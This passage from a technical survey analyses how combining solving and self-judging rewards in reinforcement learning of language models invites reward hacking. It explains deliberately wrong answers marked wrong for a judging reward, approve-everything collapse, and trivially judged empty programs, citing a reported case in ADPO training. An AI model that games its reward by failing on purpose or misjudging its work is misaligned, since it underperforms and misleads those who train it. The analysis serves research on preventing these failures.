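Using outside labels for both roles removes the incentive to make the verifier lenient. But if a developer adds the reward for solving to the reward for judging and trains on the sum, a model can still get a higher total reward by failing a problem than by trying to solve it, even when every label is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question and then marks its own answer right or wrong. It earns one point for a correct answer and one point for an accurate mark. Let $p$ be its chance of solving the problem and $v$ its chance of marking its own attempt accurately. An honest attempt earns $p+v$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer that the model marks wrong always earns 1. With $p=0.3$ and $v=0.6$, an honest attempt averages only 0.9, so the model earns more by answering wrongly on purpose.

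### How well the model has to judge itself

Deliberate failure earns more reward whenever $v<1-p$. If a model attempts every problem honestly but marks every answer wrong, its marks are correct for a fraction $1-p$ of its answers. The model in the example, with $v=0.6$, therefore judges its own work less accurately than if it always wrote "wrong", which would give it $v=0.7$.

Such poor judgement is plausible, because models tend to mark their own answers correct. A model that marks every answer correct has $v=p$ and earns $2p$, which is less than 1 on any problem it solves less than half the time.

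Better judging removes the advantage of failing on purpose, but it may leave the model little incentive to solve hard problems. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones and marks them all wrong, it earns $p+(1-p)=1$ whatever $p$ is. Improving from 5% to 45% correct doesn't raise its total reward, since each extra correct answer adds a point for solving and removes one for judging.

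GRPO can reinforce wrong answers in this way even when the model isn't deliberately failing. In the counting problem, solutions A and C are correct and B and D are wrong. Suppose the model marks A and D right and B and C wrong. The total rewards for A, B, C and D are then 2, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so GRPO treats the correct solution C the same as the wrong solution B.

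The result is worse on a harder problem where all four solutions are wrong. If the model marks only one of them as wrong, the total rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0), and the advantages are +1.73 for that solution and −0.58 for the others. A reward for correctness alone would have produced no update from this group, but the combined reward makes every token of that wrong solution more likely. Blatantly wrong solutions are probably the easiest to identify as wrong, so they will receive a disproportionate share of these positive advantages.

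Normalising the two rewards separately before adding them does not solve this. *GDPO* (2026) proposes separate normalisation because GRPO loses information when it works on totals. With two outputs and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO reduces the six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order, to two patterns of advantages, while separate normalisation keeps three. In the group of four wrong solutions, however, the solving reward is the same for all, so the judging reward still determines which solution is reinforced. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that adding normalised advantages still weights the rewards implicitly and lets conflicting aims interfere with each other.

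### The exploit in practice

Qiu and colleagues ran into this problem while developing ADPO (Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization). They train vision-language models to write their reasoning, an answer and a score between 0 and 1 for that answer, all in one output. When they summed the answer reward and the score reward, the model learned to give obviously incorrect answers with very low scores. They do not report how often it did so.

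The score reward had a problem of its own. In its simplest form it paid 1 when a high score went with a correct answer or a low score with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. As a model improves, most of its answers become correct, and a high score is usually the right one. If 80% of answers are correct, a model that scores everything 1 earns the reward 80% of the time. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and catches 60% of wrong ones is far more useful, but it earns the reward only 76% of the time:

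$$0.8\cdot0.8+0.2\cdot0.6=0.76.$$

In the run that Qiu and colleagues describe, over 80% of the responses that earned this reward contained correct answers, and nearly all scores reached 1 within 17 steps. The result looks like always-yes collapse, but it happened because wrong answers had become too rare to make discrimination worthwhile. Approving a wrong answer earned nothing in this run.

Qiu and colleagues attribute this dead end to equal scores, which they say produce equal rewards and therefore no advantages. That is true when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. In a mixed group the rewards still differ, because a score of 1 is correct for some answers and wrong for others. A better explanation for mixed groups is that the gradient of a token's log-probability is close to zero once the model is nearly certain to write that token, so even a large advantage hardly changes the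 token's probability.

### Ranking answers within a group

ADPO replaces the simple score reward with one for ranking. Let $s_i$ be the score that the model gives answer $i$ and $u_i$ the answer's real quality. The method compares each answer only with answers in the group that are better or worse than it. The reward, which is 0 if there are none, is the share of these comparisons in which the better answer has the higher score:

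$$r^{\text{rank}}_i=\frac{\text{number of } j \text{ with } (s_i-s_j)(u_i-u_j)>0}{\text{number of } j \text{ with } u_j\neq u_i}.$$

Suppose the model scores the correct solutions A and C at 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong solutions B and D at 0.7 and 0.2. A gets a reward of 1 because it outscores both wrong solutions. C gets 0.5 because it outscores only D. B also gets 0.5 because it ranks correctly below A but wrongly above C. D gets 1 because it ranks below both correct solutions. Ties get no reward, so a model that scores every solution 1 gets 0 instead of 0.8.

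For tasks with degrees of success, such as drawing a box around an object, the method compares only answers whose quality differs by more than a margin. Qiu and colleagues tried five margins, and 0.1 gave the best overall accuracy. The scores from this training are useful only for ranking, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of being correct.

### Separate advantages for answers and scores

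ADPO's defence against deliberate failure is to calculate one set of advantages from the answer rewards and another from the ranking rewards. Token masks then decide which tokens each set may update, so that token $t$ of output $i$ has the advantage

$$A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}A_i^{\text{answer}} & \text{if the token belongs to the reasoning or the answer,}\\ A_i^{\text{score}} & \text{if it belongs to the score.}\end{cases}$$

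In the example above, solution D is wrong and has a suitably low score. Its answer tokens get an advantage of −1 and its score tokens get +1. With a single summed reward, all of D's tokens would have shared an advantage of −0.45, so the reward for the low score would have cancelled over half the penalty for the wrong answer. With the masks, the reward for a score no longer changes the advantage of the answer tokens before it, although both rewards still update the same weights.

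Qiu and colleagues tested each component on MathVista (mathematics with images), ReasonSeg (finding an object from a description) and AndroidControl (operating a phone). The table gives the percent accuracy of a single answer and of the highest-scoring of eight answers, and the AUC of the scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Training | One answer | Best of eight | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Simple score reward | 61.9 | 63.4 | 0.509 |
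| MathVista | Summed rewards | 61.5 | 63.1 | 0.504 |
| MathVista | Full ADPO | 62.4 | 65.0 | 0.522 |
| ReasonSeg | Simple score reward | 71.8 | 72.6 | 0.636 |
| ReasonSeg | Summed rewards | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.641 |
| ReasonSeg | Full ADPO | 71.7 | 73.5 | 0.672 |
| AndroidControl | Simple score reward | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0.609 |
| AndroidControl | Summed rewards | 71.0 | 70.4 | 0.542 |
| AndroidControl | Full ADPO | 70.9 | 72.7 | 0.727 |

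Summing the rewards lowered single-answer accuracy by 0.9 points on MathVista and 1.3 on ReasonSeg, and made practically no difference on AndroidControl. These effects are much smaller than Qiu and colleagues suggest when they say that summing severely degrades the model's answers. All three models trained on summed rewards still beat the untrained ones, which scored 57.9, 68.4 and 61.3.

One likely reason is that the summed runs used the ranking reward, which already limits the exploit. A wrong answer can earn a ranking point only if another answer in its group is correct. If every answer is wrong, there are no comparisons and all of them earn 0, so a model that always failed on purpose would get no reward. Under the simple score reward, that model would get the full reward. The ablations do not include a run that summed the answer reward with the simple score reward, which should cause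 the most damage according to the p + v argument.

Summing the rewards harmed the scores more than the answers. With summed rewards, the AUC on AndroidControl was 0.542, compared with 0.727 with separate rewards, and choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers was slightly worse than taking a single answer. The simple score reward also made selection useless on that task, though its AUC of 0.609 means that the scores had not all settled at 1. On MathVista, even the full method's AUC was barely above chance, but selection by score still reached 65.0%, compared with 64.0% for a majority vote among the same model's answers.

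Learning to score did little harm to single-answer accuracy. Compared with GRPO trained on the answer reward alone, ADPO was 0.2 points better on MathVista and 0.6 better on ReasonSeg, but 0.1 worse on AndroidControl and on GUI Odyssey, another phone benchmark. The largest loss was on MMMU, a set of college-level questions unlike the training data, where ADPO reached 47.7% accuracy and GRPO reached 48.7%. Qiu and colleagues give no error estimates, so differences this small may be noise. ADPO increased training time by about 10%.

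*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses a similar design for accuracy and calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It finds that the gradients for the two goals conflict, and reports that optimising them separately gives much better calibration with no loss of reasoning performance.

### Middling scores in V1-PairRL

V1-PairRL, the method of Singh and colleagues, also rewards the two roles separately, but it separates them further by using different prompts. The model first writes programs, and unit tests alone decide their reward. In a separate call, the model reads two of these programs and scores each from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1. If $c_i$ is 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails, the reward for judging the pair is

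$$r_{\text{verif}}=\frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbb{1}\big[|s_i-c_i|\le0.2\big]\,\big(1-|s_i-c_i|\big).$$

A score therefore earns a reward only if it is at least 0.8 for a correct program or at most 0.2 for a wrong one. Singh and colleagues added this threshold to prevent what they call the "Safe Bet Collapse", in which the model scores every program near 0.5. They explain that a middling score limits the risk of being very wrong.

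This explanation is incomplete, because training maximises the average reward and a lower risk does not raise the average. Suppose the model believes that a program is correct with probability $q$. Without the threshold, a score of $s$ earns on average

$$q\,s+(1-q)(1-s).$$

This is linear in $s$, so the best score is 1 if $q$ is above 0.5 and 0 if $q$ is below it. At $q=0.5$, all scores earn the same. A judge that can't tell a correct program from a wrong one is at exactly this point when it sees one of each, so the reward doesn't move it away from a middling score. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns 0, while a guess of 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average.

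The threshold makes the verifier choose between correct and incorrect, but the reward does not train it to express uncertainty. A verifier that gives a program a 60% chance of being correct maximizes its expected reward by scoring it 1. This may not matter much for choosing between programs, since only the order of their scores counts.

Singh and colleagues also trained a version that scores one program at a time. They report that leaving the threshold out of this version made solution generation collapse, but they give no figures. The scores are not part of the generator's reward, so the damage most likely came through the shared weights.

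### Empty programs that are easy to judge

Singh and colleagues call the other failure the "Empty Solution Loop". They argue that if the verifier trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the generator may start to write empty or trivially wrong programs. The verifier can easily score these near 0 and earn a high reward. To prevent this, V1-PairRL trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

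It is not obvious how this loop could start, because the generator earns nothing when the verifier is right. The full gradient of the judging reward shows what would have to happen. Let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the two programs and $d$ the text of the judgement. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{verif}}]=\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{verif}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A,y_B\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{verif}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(d\mid x,y_A,y_B)\big].$$

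The term with $\pi_\theta(y_A,y_B\mid x)$ makes the model more likely to write programs that are easy to judge, which is the incentive behind the loop. The term with $\pi_\theta(d\mid x,y_A,y_B)$ trains the judging. In the objective that Singh and colleagues describe, program tokens get their advantages from the unit tests alone, and the finished programs enter the judging prompt as fixed text. This leaves out the first term, which would reward empty programs. An implementation that mistakenly applied the judging reward to the program tokens would restore it.

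Verification training could still harm the generator through their shared weights. When all the sampled programs for a problem fail, the unit tests give the generator no learning signal. If the verifier trains on pairs of these failures, its updates change the shared weights, and the generator's reward on that problem produces no gradient to counteract them. This could make the programs worse, but there is no clear reason why it should make them empty.

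The loop could also keep a generator stuck if it had begun to write empty programs for some other reason. The generator would get no learning signal from groups in which every program failed, while the verifier would still earn nearly full reward. The total reward would then look healthy even though the generator had stopped learning.

Singh and colleagues write that the generator "may collapse" in this way, but they do not show that their pairing rule is necessary. Their ablation section instead compares training the verifier on current programs with training it on programs prepared in advance. Training without the pairing rule and counting the empty programs would show whether the loop occurs.

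The rule also reduces the verifier's training data for hard problems. V1-PairRL samples four programs per problem. If each has a 10% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, so about two thirds of these groups provide no training data. The verifier also never trains on pairs of wrong programs, though it will often have to compare such pairs when it is used on hard problems.

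### Weighting the sum

Besides adding the two rewards equally or keeping them separate, a developer can give solving more weight than judging or multiply the two rewards. The table shows what a model receives under each method when each reward is either 0 or 1. The weights 0.76 and 0.24 come from DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues' theorem-proving model.

| Answer and mark | Plain sum | Weighted sum | Product | Separate: answer tokens / mark tokens |
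|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, marked right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Correct, marked wrong | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong, marked wrong | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Wrong, marked right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

DeepSeekMath-V2's generator writes a proof $Y$ followed by an analysis $Z$ of that proof, which ends in a score $s'$. A separately trained verifier gives the proof its own score $s$. Both scores can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is

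$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's score $s$, and $R_{\text{format}}$ checks the layout of the output. $R_{\text{meta}}$ measures whether the flaws listed in the analysis are real and justify its score. Without that factor, the generator could get the full reward for self-assessment by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing flaws to justify it.

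Shao and colleagues intended this reward to favour admitting errors over falsely claiming success. In earlier tests, a generator that had to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward weights determine whether rewarding the generator for admitting errors also gives it an incentive to answer wrongly.

With scores of only 0 or 1, and with $v$ as the average of $R_Z$ on honest attempts, an honest attempt earns $0.76p+0.24v$. A deliberately wrong proof with an accurate analysis earns 0.24. Honest effort wins only when

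$$p>\frac{0.24}{0.76}(1-v)\approx0.316\,(1-v).$$

At $v=0.6$, honest effort earns more than a deliberately wrong answer if the model's chance of success is above 12.6%, compared with 40% under a plain sum. In the example with $p=0.3$, honest effort now earns 0.372 and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.24. A generator that calls all its proofs correct, so that $v=p$, needs a success rate above 24% instead of 50%. If the generator judges its proofs at least as accurately as it would by always writing "wrong", honest effort earns more under any weighting that favours solving, however hard the problem is.

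The weights protect less when every proof in a group fails. Suppose four proofs all score 0 and only one has an accurate analysis, so the rewards are (0.24, 0, 0, 0). If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 for the response with the accurate analysis and −0.58 for the others. These are the same as with a plain sum, because the division cancels the weight. The reward formula does not restrict the effect of a good analysis to the analysis tokens, so the failed proof could become more likely too. Half marks for nearly complete proofs make such groups less common. Shao and colleagues do not explain how they chose the weights or report results with any others, so it is unclear how much the choice matters in practice.

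### Asking for a probability

A plain sum can be safe if the model states how likely its answer is to be correct and the reward scores that probability in the right way. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give one point for a correct answer and subtract the squared error of the model's stated confidence $q$, a penalty known as the Brier score:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They considered the possibility that a model would give answers that were certain to be wrong in order to predict their outcome perfectly, and they proved that this does not pay. For any answer, the best confidence is its true chance of being correct, and among answers with that confidence, the most likely one earns the most.

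Expanding the average reward shows why, and also where the guarantee stops. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

A guaranteed failure with zero confidence earns a reward of 0. A calibrated attempt, with $q=p$, earns $p^2$ on average, which is more than 0 unless success is impossible. But an attempt averages more than 0 only when $q$ is less than $2p$, so an overconfident model can still gain by failing on purpose. At $p=0.3$ and $q=0.8$, for example, an attempt averages −0.16.

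The choice of penalty matters because some standard penalties have no upper limit. If the reward uses the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared error, a calibrated attempt at $p=0.3$ earns $0.3-0.61=-0.31$ on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong still earns 0, so it is the better choice until an attempt's chance of success reaches about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that their result extends to other proper scoring rules if their values are bounded.

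One experiment used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with some of the passages needed to answer them removed. Accuracy was 62.1% with the combined reward and 63.0% with a reward for correctness alone. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the combined reward and 0.37 with the correctness reward.

Before training, the model's accuracy was 39.7% and its average squared error was 0.53. Its combined reward on the test questions would therefore have averaged about −0.13, less than it could have earned by always failing with zero confidence. Training still raised accuracy by more than 22 points. The model could also raise its reward by lowering its confidence or finding better answers, and it evidently did so in this run. The p + v calculation identifies when failing on purpose would earn more reward,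 but it does not predict that training will find that strategy.

### Multiplying the rewards

Multiplying the solving reward by the judging reward removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because a wrong answer gets 0 however the model judges it. For the same reason, it removes any incentive to judge wrong answers accurately. The model is rewarded only when it answers correctly and judges that answer correct, so its best policy is to judge every answer correct, and training would push it towards that policy even with perfect labels.

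In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse another problem with multiplying rewards. Their model judges whether an image matches a text prompt and, if it does not, draws a box around the error. Both objectives are verification tasks, and the model generates no images during this training. In what they call joint training, the model earns a reward on a mismatched image only if its verdict is correct and its box is in the right place.

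The model thus learns nothing about drawing boxes from any image that it misjudges. Let $p_{\text{acc}}$ be the accuracy of its verdicts, $e$ the box, $\hat y$ the verdict and $J^{(e)}_{\text{joint}}$ the part of the objective that trains the box. Zhang and colleagues state the following theorem:

$$\big\lVert\nabla_\theta J^{(e)}_{\text{joint}}\big\rVert\le p_{\text{acc}}(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert R_{\text{meta}}(e)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(e\mid x,\hat y)\rVert\big].$$

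Here $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the reward for the box. As accuracy approaches zero, so does the gradient that teaches the model to locate errors. (Their proof uses the largest value over all images instead of the average, but the conclusion is the same.) They also show that the gradient becomes noisier. If the verdict's correctness is independent of the gradient for the box, the signal-to-noise ratio is at most $p_{\text{acc}}$ times what it would be with separate rewards.

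The product also favours approval. Suppose the model believes that an image is mismatched with probability $f$, and its boxes are accurate enough a fraction $m$ of the time. Saying "match" earns $1-f$ on average and saying "mismatch" earns $fm$, so reporting an error pays only if

$$f>\frac{1}{1+m}.$$

OmniVerifier-7B, one of the two models that Zhang and colleagues trained, located 29% of errors in synthetic test images before this training. At that rate, it would need about 78% confidence in a mismatch before reporting one.

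Their alternative is to train the two skills on separate examples. All the images train the verdict, and a second copy of the mismatched ones trains only the box. After 80 steps, OmniVerifier-7B located 54.5% of the synthetic errors with joint training and 71.0% with separate training. For the other model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 66.5% and 78.0%, up from 37.5% before training. Separate training improved verdicts much less. On ViVerBench, a benchmark for judging images, OmniVerifier-7B scored 66.1% with joint training and 66.8% with separate training, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.1% and 68.0%.

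Separate training used 50% more examples in each batch because of the copies. When Zhang and colleagues made the batches the same size, the advantage of separate training barely changed.

Joint training slowed the learning of boxes in these experiments but did not stop it, as one would expect when the models' verdicts were already about 65% accurate on ViVerBench. Multiplying the solving and judging rewards could do much more damage, because the judging gradient would then be limited by the rate at which the model solves problems, which can be close to zero on hard problems. By the same argument, a 5% success rate would leave the judging gradient with at most a twentieth of its signal-to-noise ratio, and all of that signal would come from correct answers.

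## Gradient interference and methods that act on the gradients

Learning to judge solutions can make a model worse at producing them, because the weight update that most improves one skill may damage the other. This can happen even when the developer labels both solutions and judgements accurately and never rewards a wrong answer.

### Interference in a single step

Let $J_s(\theta)$ be the average reward for solving and $J_v(\theta)$ the average reward for judging, with gradients $g_s$ (the generation gradient) and $g_v$ (the verification gradient). If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the verification gradient, the solving reward changes by

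$$J_s(\theta+\eta g_v)-J_s(\theta)\approx\eta\,g_s\cdot g_v.$$

If the dot product is negative, the step for judging harms solving, and a step for solving harms judging by the same amount.

Most training runs step along a combination $g$ of the two gradients, so the effect on solving is $\eta\,g_s\cdot g$. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) states that, to first order, a shared update harms an objective if and only if that objective's gradient has a negative dot product with the whole update. A conflict between the two gradients does not guarantee harm, because each objective's own gradient is also part of the update and may outweigh the other.

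A model with only two weights might have a generation gradient of $(1,0)$ and a verification gradient of $(-2,1)$, whose dot product is $-2$. Adding them gives an update of $(-1,1)$, which changes the solving reward by $-1$ and the judging reward by $2+1=3$, both multiplied by the step size. The total reward rises by 2 times the step size, so a plot of the total would show steady progress while the model got worse at solving.

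Now give verification a weight of $\lambda$. The update becomes $(1-2\lambda,\lambda)$, and the rewards change as follows:

$$\text{solving: }1-2\lambda,\qquad\text{judging: }-2+5\lambda.$$

The model improves at both solving and judging only if $\lambda$ is between 0.4 and 0.5. It gets worse at judging with a smaller weight and worse at solving with a larger one.

For any two conflicting gradients, this window of workable weights runs from $|g_s\cdot g_v|/\lVert g_v\rVert^2$ to $\lVert g_s\rVert^2/|g_s\cdot g_v|$. The largest weight is $1/\cos^2\phi$ times the smallest, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. In the example, the cosine is −0.89 and the ratio is 1.25. With a cosine of −0.1, the ratio would be 100 and almost any sensible weight would work, but the window closes as the cosine approaches −1.

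### Size, noise and forgetting

When two objectives have gradients at right angles, a step along one gradient does not worsen the other objective to first order, but the two must share the length of the step, which training often limits. If the gradients are equally long, a step of fixed length along their sum gives each objective about 71% of the improvement it would get from a step of the same length along its own gradient. With $M$ such gradients, the fraction is $1/\sqrt M$. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* calls this gradient dilution. The cosines in its experiments closely followed $1/\sqrt M$, which suggests that dilution rather than conflict was the main obstacle there.

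Dilution is worse for the weaker objective when the gradients differ in size. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), a study of models that both interpret and produce images, analyzes two gradients at right angles, one ten times as long as the other. The combined update points about 5.7 degrees away from the longer gradient, so the weaker objective makes little progress, though it isn't damaged.

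Noise can make two objectives look unrelated when they agree. A training batch gives an estimate of the true gradient, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) rates such estimates by their expected cosine with the true gradient. If the noise has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, that cosine is about $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$, and two independent estimates of the same gradient have a cosine of about 0.1. At that noise level, a measured cosine of 0.1 between the generation and verification gradients is consistent with true gradients that point in the same direction.

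*Decoupling Endpoint and Semantic Transition Learning for Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval* (2026), a paper on image search, splits the gradients of a single objective into two groups and measures how well the groups agree as a baseline. It treats only disagreement beyond that baseline as evidence of conflict between objectives.

Forgetting builds up over many steps, and the dot product of the solving and judging gradients can be zero even when it occurs. Suppose the solving reward depends on one weight $a$ as $-\tfrac12a^2$ and the model has reached the maximum at $a=0$. The solving gradient is zero there, so its dot product with any judging gradient is also zero. A judging step that moves $a$ by 0.01 lowers the solving reward by only 0.00005, but a hundred such steps in the same direction lower it by 0.5. Prolonged training on judging alone could therefore erase solving ability even if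 the gradients showed no conflict at the start.

A verifier can also forget how to catch a mistake that the generator stops making and later repeats. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic alongside a policy that learns from demonstrations, and guards against this forgetting by drawing half of the critic's prompts from a store of all the policy's past outputs.

### How interference differs from rewriting and bad rewards

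The same arithmetic applies when training changes the verifier's verdicts, but this misdirects the generator only if those verdicts supply its reward. Training both roles on outside labels keeps the standard fixed, but their gradients can still conflict and make that standard harder to reach.

Using separate weights for the generator and verifier would end gradient interference, but it would not fix a badly combined reward, which is a fault in the objective. If both models received the plain sum of the two rewards, that sum could still reward the generator for deliberately wrong answers.

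(Interference can also arise within one role, as it did between prompts in the multiplication experiment of Li, Pandey and Chen.)

### What token masks leave shared

ADPO, the method of Qiu and colleagues, gives answer tokens and score tokens separate advantages. Leaving out clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over outputs, its gradient is

$$g=\underbrace{\sum_{t\in\text{answer}}A^{\text{answer}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}_{g_s}+\underbrace{\sum_{t\in\text{score}}A^{\text{score}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}_{g_v}.$$

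The masks remove the terms in which a reward for one part would reinforce the other, but both sums are gradients with respect to the same $\theta$ and can still conflict. For example, if the gradient for the answers is $(1,0)$ and the gradient for the verifications is $(-2,1)$, they add up to $(-1,1)$, and the combined update makes the answers worse.

The overlap is hard to avoid in a language model. To write a score, the model has to process its reasoning and its answer with the same layers that produced them, and the gradient from the score tokens flows back into those layers.

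Qiu and colleagues write that their design "prevents gradient interference", but they use "reducing" in the caption to their diagram of the method. "Prevents" is correct if interference means crediting a reward to the wrong tokens. If it means damage through shared weights, the masks don't guarantee even a reduction, because removing the terms that credit the wrong tokens can leave the remaining gradients more or less aligned than before.

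ADPO nevertheless lost little or no accuracy on most benchmarks. This may be partly because the score is short. If a 500-token output ends in a five-token score and the loss averages over all 500 tokens, the score tokens carry 1% of the weight. The effect is similar to that of a small $\lambda$, which mostly protects solving accuracy.

### Policy and value networks

A similar conflict arose in reinforcement learning before language models had verifiers. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic), which predicts the policy's future reward. Both are often output layers on one shared network, called the trunk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes this design as common. It warns that the shared features may become good for prediction but poor for choosing actions if the critic's loss dominates, and that the critic may become inaccurate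 and destabilise training if the actor's loss dominates.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, separated the two without giving up the shared features. Their method alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the policy and the value function are separate networks, each with its own loss. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict values through an extra output layer, while a penalty holds its behaviour in place:

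$$L^{\text{joint}}=L^{\text{value}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The policy network thus acquires features that help predict rewards, and the KL term limits how much this changes its choice of actions.

On 16 procedurally generated game environments, Phasic Policy Gradient needed less experience than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in nearly every case. The PPO baseline's policy and value function shared a trunk, and the weight between their losses was near-optimal, so tuning that weight had not removed the disadvantage of sharing. Some of the gain came from training each objective for a more suitable number of passes over the data, which is hard to do in a shared network. PPO worked best with three passes over each batch, whereas the separated policy needed only one and value training in the auxiliary phase kept benefiting up to about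 six.

Cobbe and colleagues also built a version with a single network. During the policy phase, it blocks the value function's gradient at the last shared layer, so the gradient updates only the value function's own output layer. During the auxiliary phase, the gradient updates all the weights. This version had about half the parameters of the two-network version and performed almost as well. A language model could in principle be trained to verify in the same way, by blocking the verification gradient from the shared layers most of the time and occasionally letting it through under a KL penalty. The timing would need care, because overly frequent auxiliary phases made the game-playing agents worse, probably by interfering with the policy.

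Separating the policy and value networks worked poorly on its own. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that two entirely separate networks had trained drastically worse than a shared one on these environments and had shown no sign of progress on many tasks. Without gradients from value prediction, the policy network struggled to learn useful features. The paper's method, DAAC, keeps two networks but also trains the policy network to predict advantages. *DNA* (2022) separates the networks because learning a policy is noisier than learning values, then transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy network in a separate distillation phase.

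Garcin, McInroe and colleagues' *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later gave a different account of why separation helps. When the actor and critic in a PPO agent no longer shared a trunk, the actor's features held 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's held 35% more. Knowing the level helps to predict the reward, but it also lets a policy memorise levels it has seen. Garcin and colleagues argue that no single set of features will generally be optimal for both roles. If so, a better way of combining gradients can't fully solve the problem, because the shared features are themselves a compromise.

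Later work still combines separate networks with some route for value information. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (September 2026) uses DAAC for these reasons. GRPO dropped the value network, which removed this conflict from language model training, but teaching the generator to verify adds a second objective again. The two cases are only loosely similar, because a verifier judges a particular finished solution, often in writing, while a value function predicts an average over future attempts.

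### Projecting the gradients

A developer who keeps all the weights shared can change how the gradients combine. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It leaves the gradients alone if their dot product is zero or positive. If it is negative, the method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

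$$g_s'=g_s-\frac{g_s\cdot g_v}{\lVert g_v\rVert^2}\,g_v,\qquad g_v'=g_v-\frac{g_s\cdot g_v}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s.$$

For the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$ the calculation runs as follows:

1. The dot product is −2, so the gradients conflict.
2. The generation gradient becomes $(1,0)+0.4\,(-2,1)=(0.2,0.4)$.
3. The verification gradient becomes $(-2,1)+2\,(1,0)=(0,1)$.
4. Their sum is $(0.2,1.4)$, which changes solving by $+0.2$ and judging by $-0.4+1.4=+1$.

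The table compares this update with the others. All changes are per unit of step size.

| Method | Update | Solving | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | +3 |
| Weight of 0.45 on verification | (0.1, 0.45) | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | +0.2 | +1 |
| Separate weights for each role | (1, 0) and (−2, 1) | +1 | +5 |

When two objectives conflict, PCGrad gives each one a fraction $1-\cos^2\phi$ of the gain it would get from its own gradient, which is a fifth here. That fraction is positive unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, in which case both projections are zero and training stops, possibly at a poor solution. Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex objectives and small enough steps, the method converges either to such a point or to the optimum. They expect batch noise to make exactly opposite gradients rare.

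Protecting solving reduces the gain in total reward. The plain sum and the PCGrad update in the table have the same length, but the sum raises the total reward by 2 and PCGrad raises it by 1.2. For a small step of a given length, no direction raises the total reward more than the plain sum.

Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to a "tragic triad" of conflicting gradient directions, very unequal gradient sizes and high curvature, rather than to conflict alone. When one gradient dominates and the objective curves sharply, a full-sized step improves the dominant task less, and harms the other more, than expected from the gradients. They prove that PCGrad then reaches a lower total loss after one step than the summed gradient does, if the conflict and curvature are strong enough and the step is large enough. The two-vector example meets the condition on conflict, but no finite step size satisfies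 the other conditions, so the theorem does not show that PCGrad is better than the sum in that case.

The optimiser can also make one objective worse. Adam, the usual choice for neural networks, rescales the step for each weight separately, and its first step moves every weight by the same amount. It would turn $(0.2,1.4)$ into a step along $(1,1)$, which improves solving by 1 and worsens judging by 1. PCGrad's gradients can be passed to Adam, as Yu and colleagues suggest, but PCGrad only guarantees that the projected gradient harms neither objective. The step Adam takes may still harm one.

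Gradients can also conflict on individual weights even when their dot product is positive. The gradients $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.8, so PCGrad leaves them unchanged, although they push the second weight in opposite directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found this pattern when training on several wordings of the same prompts. The cosines were consistently positive and fairly high, but many individual weights received gradients of opposite sign, so the paper used a method that acts on the signs of the gradients.

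### Tuned weights against projection

The strongest early evidence for PCGrad came from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Yu and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train one policy on many tasks. With PCGrad, the policy learned all of the tasks in a set of ten and about 70% of those in a set of 50, compared with fewer than half of either set without PCGrad.

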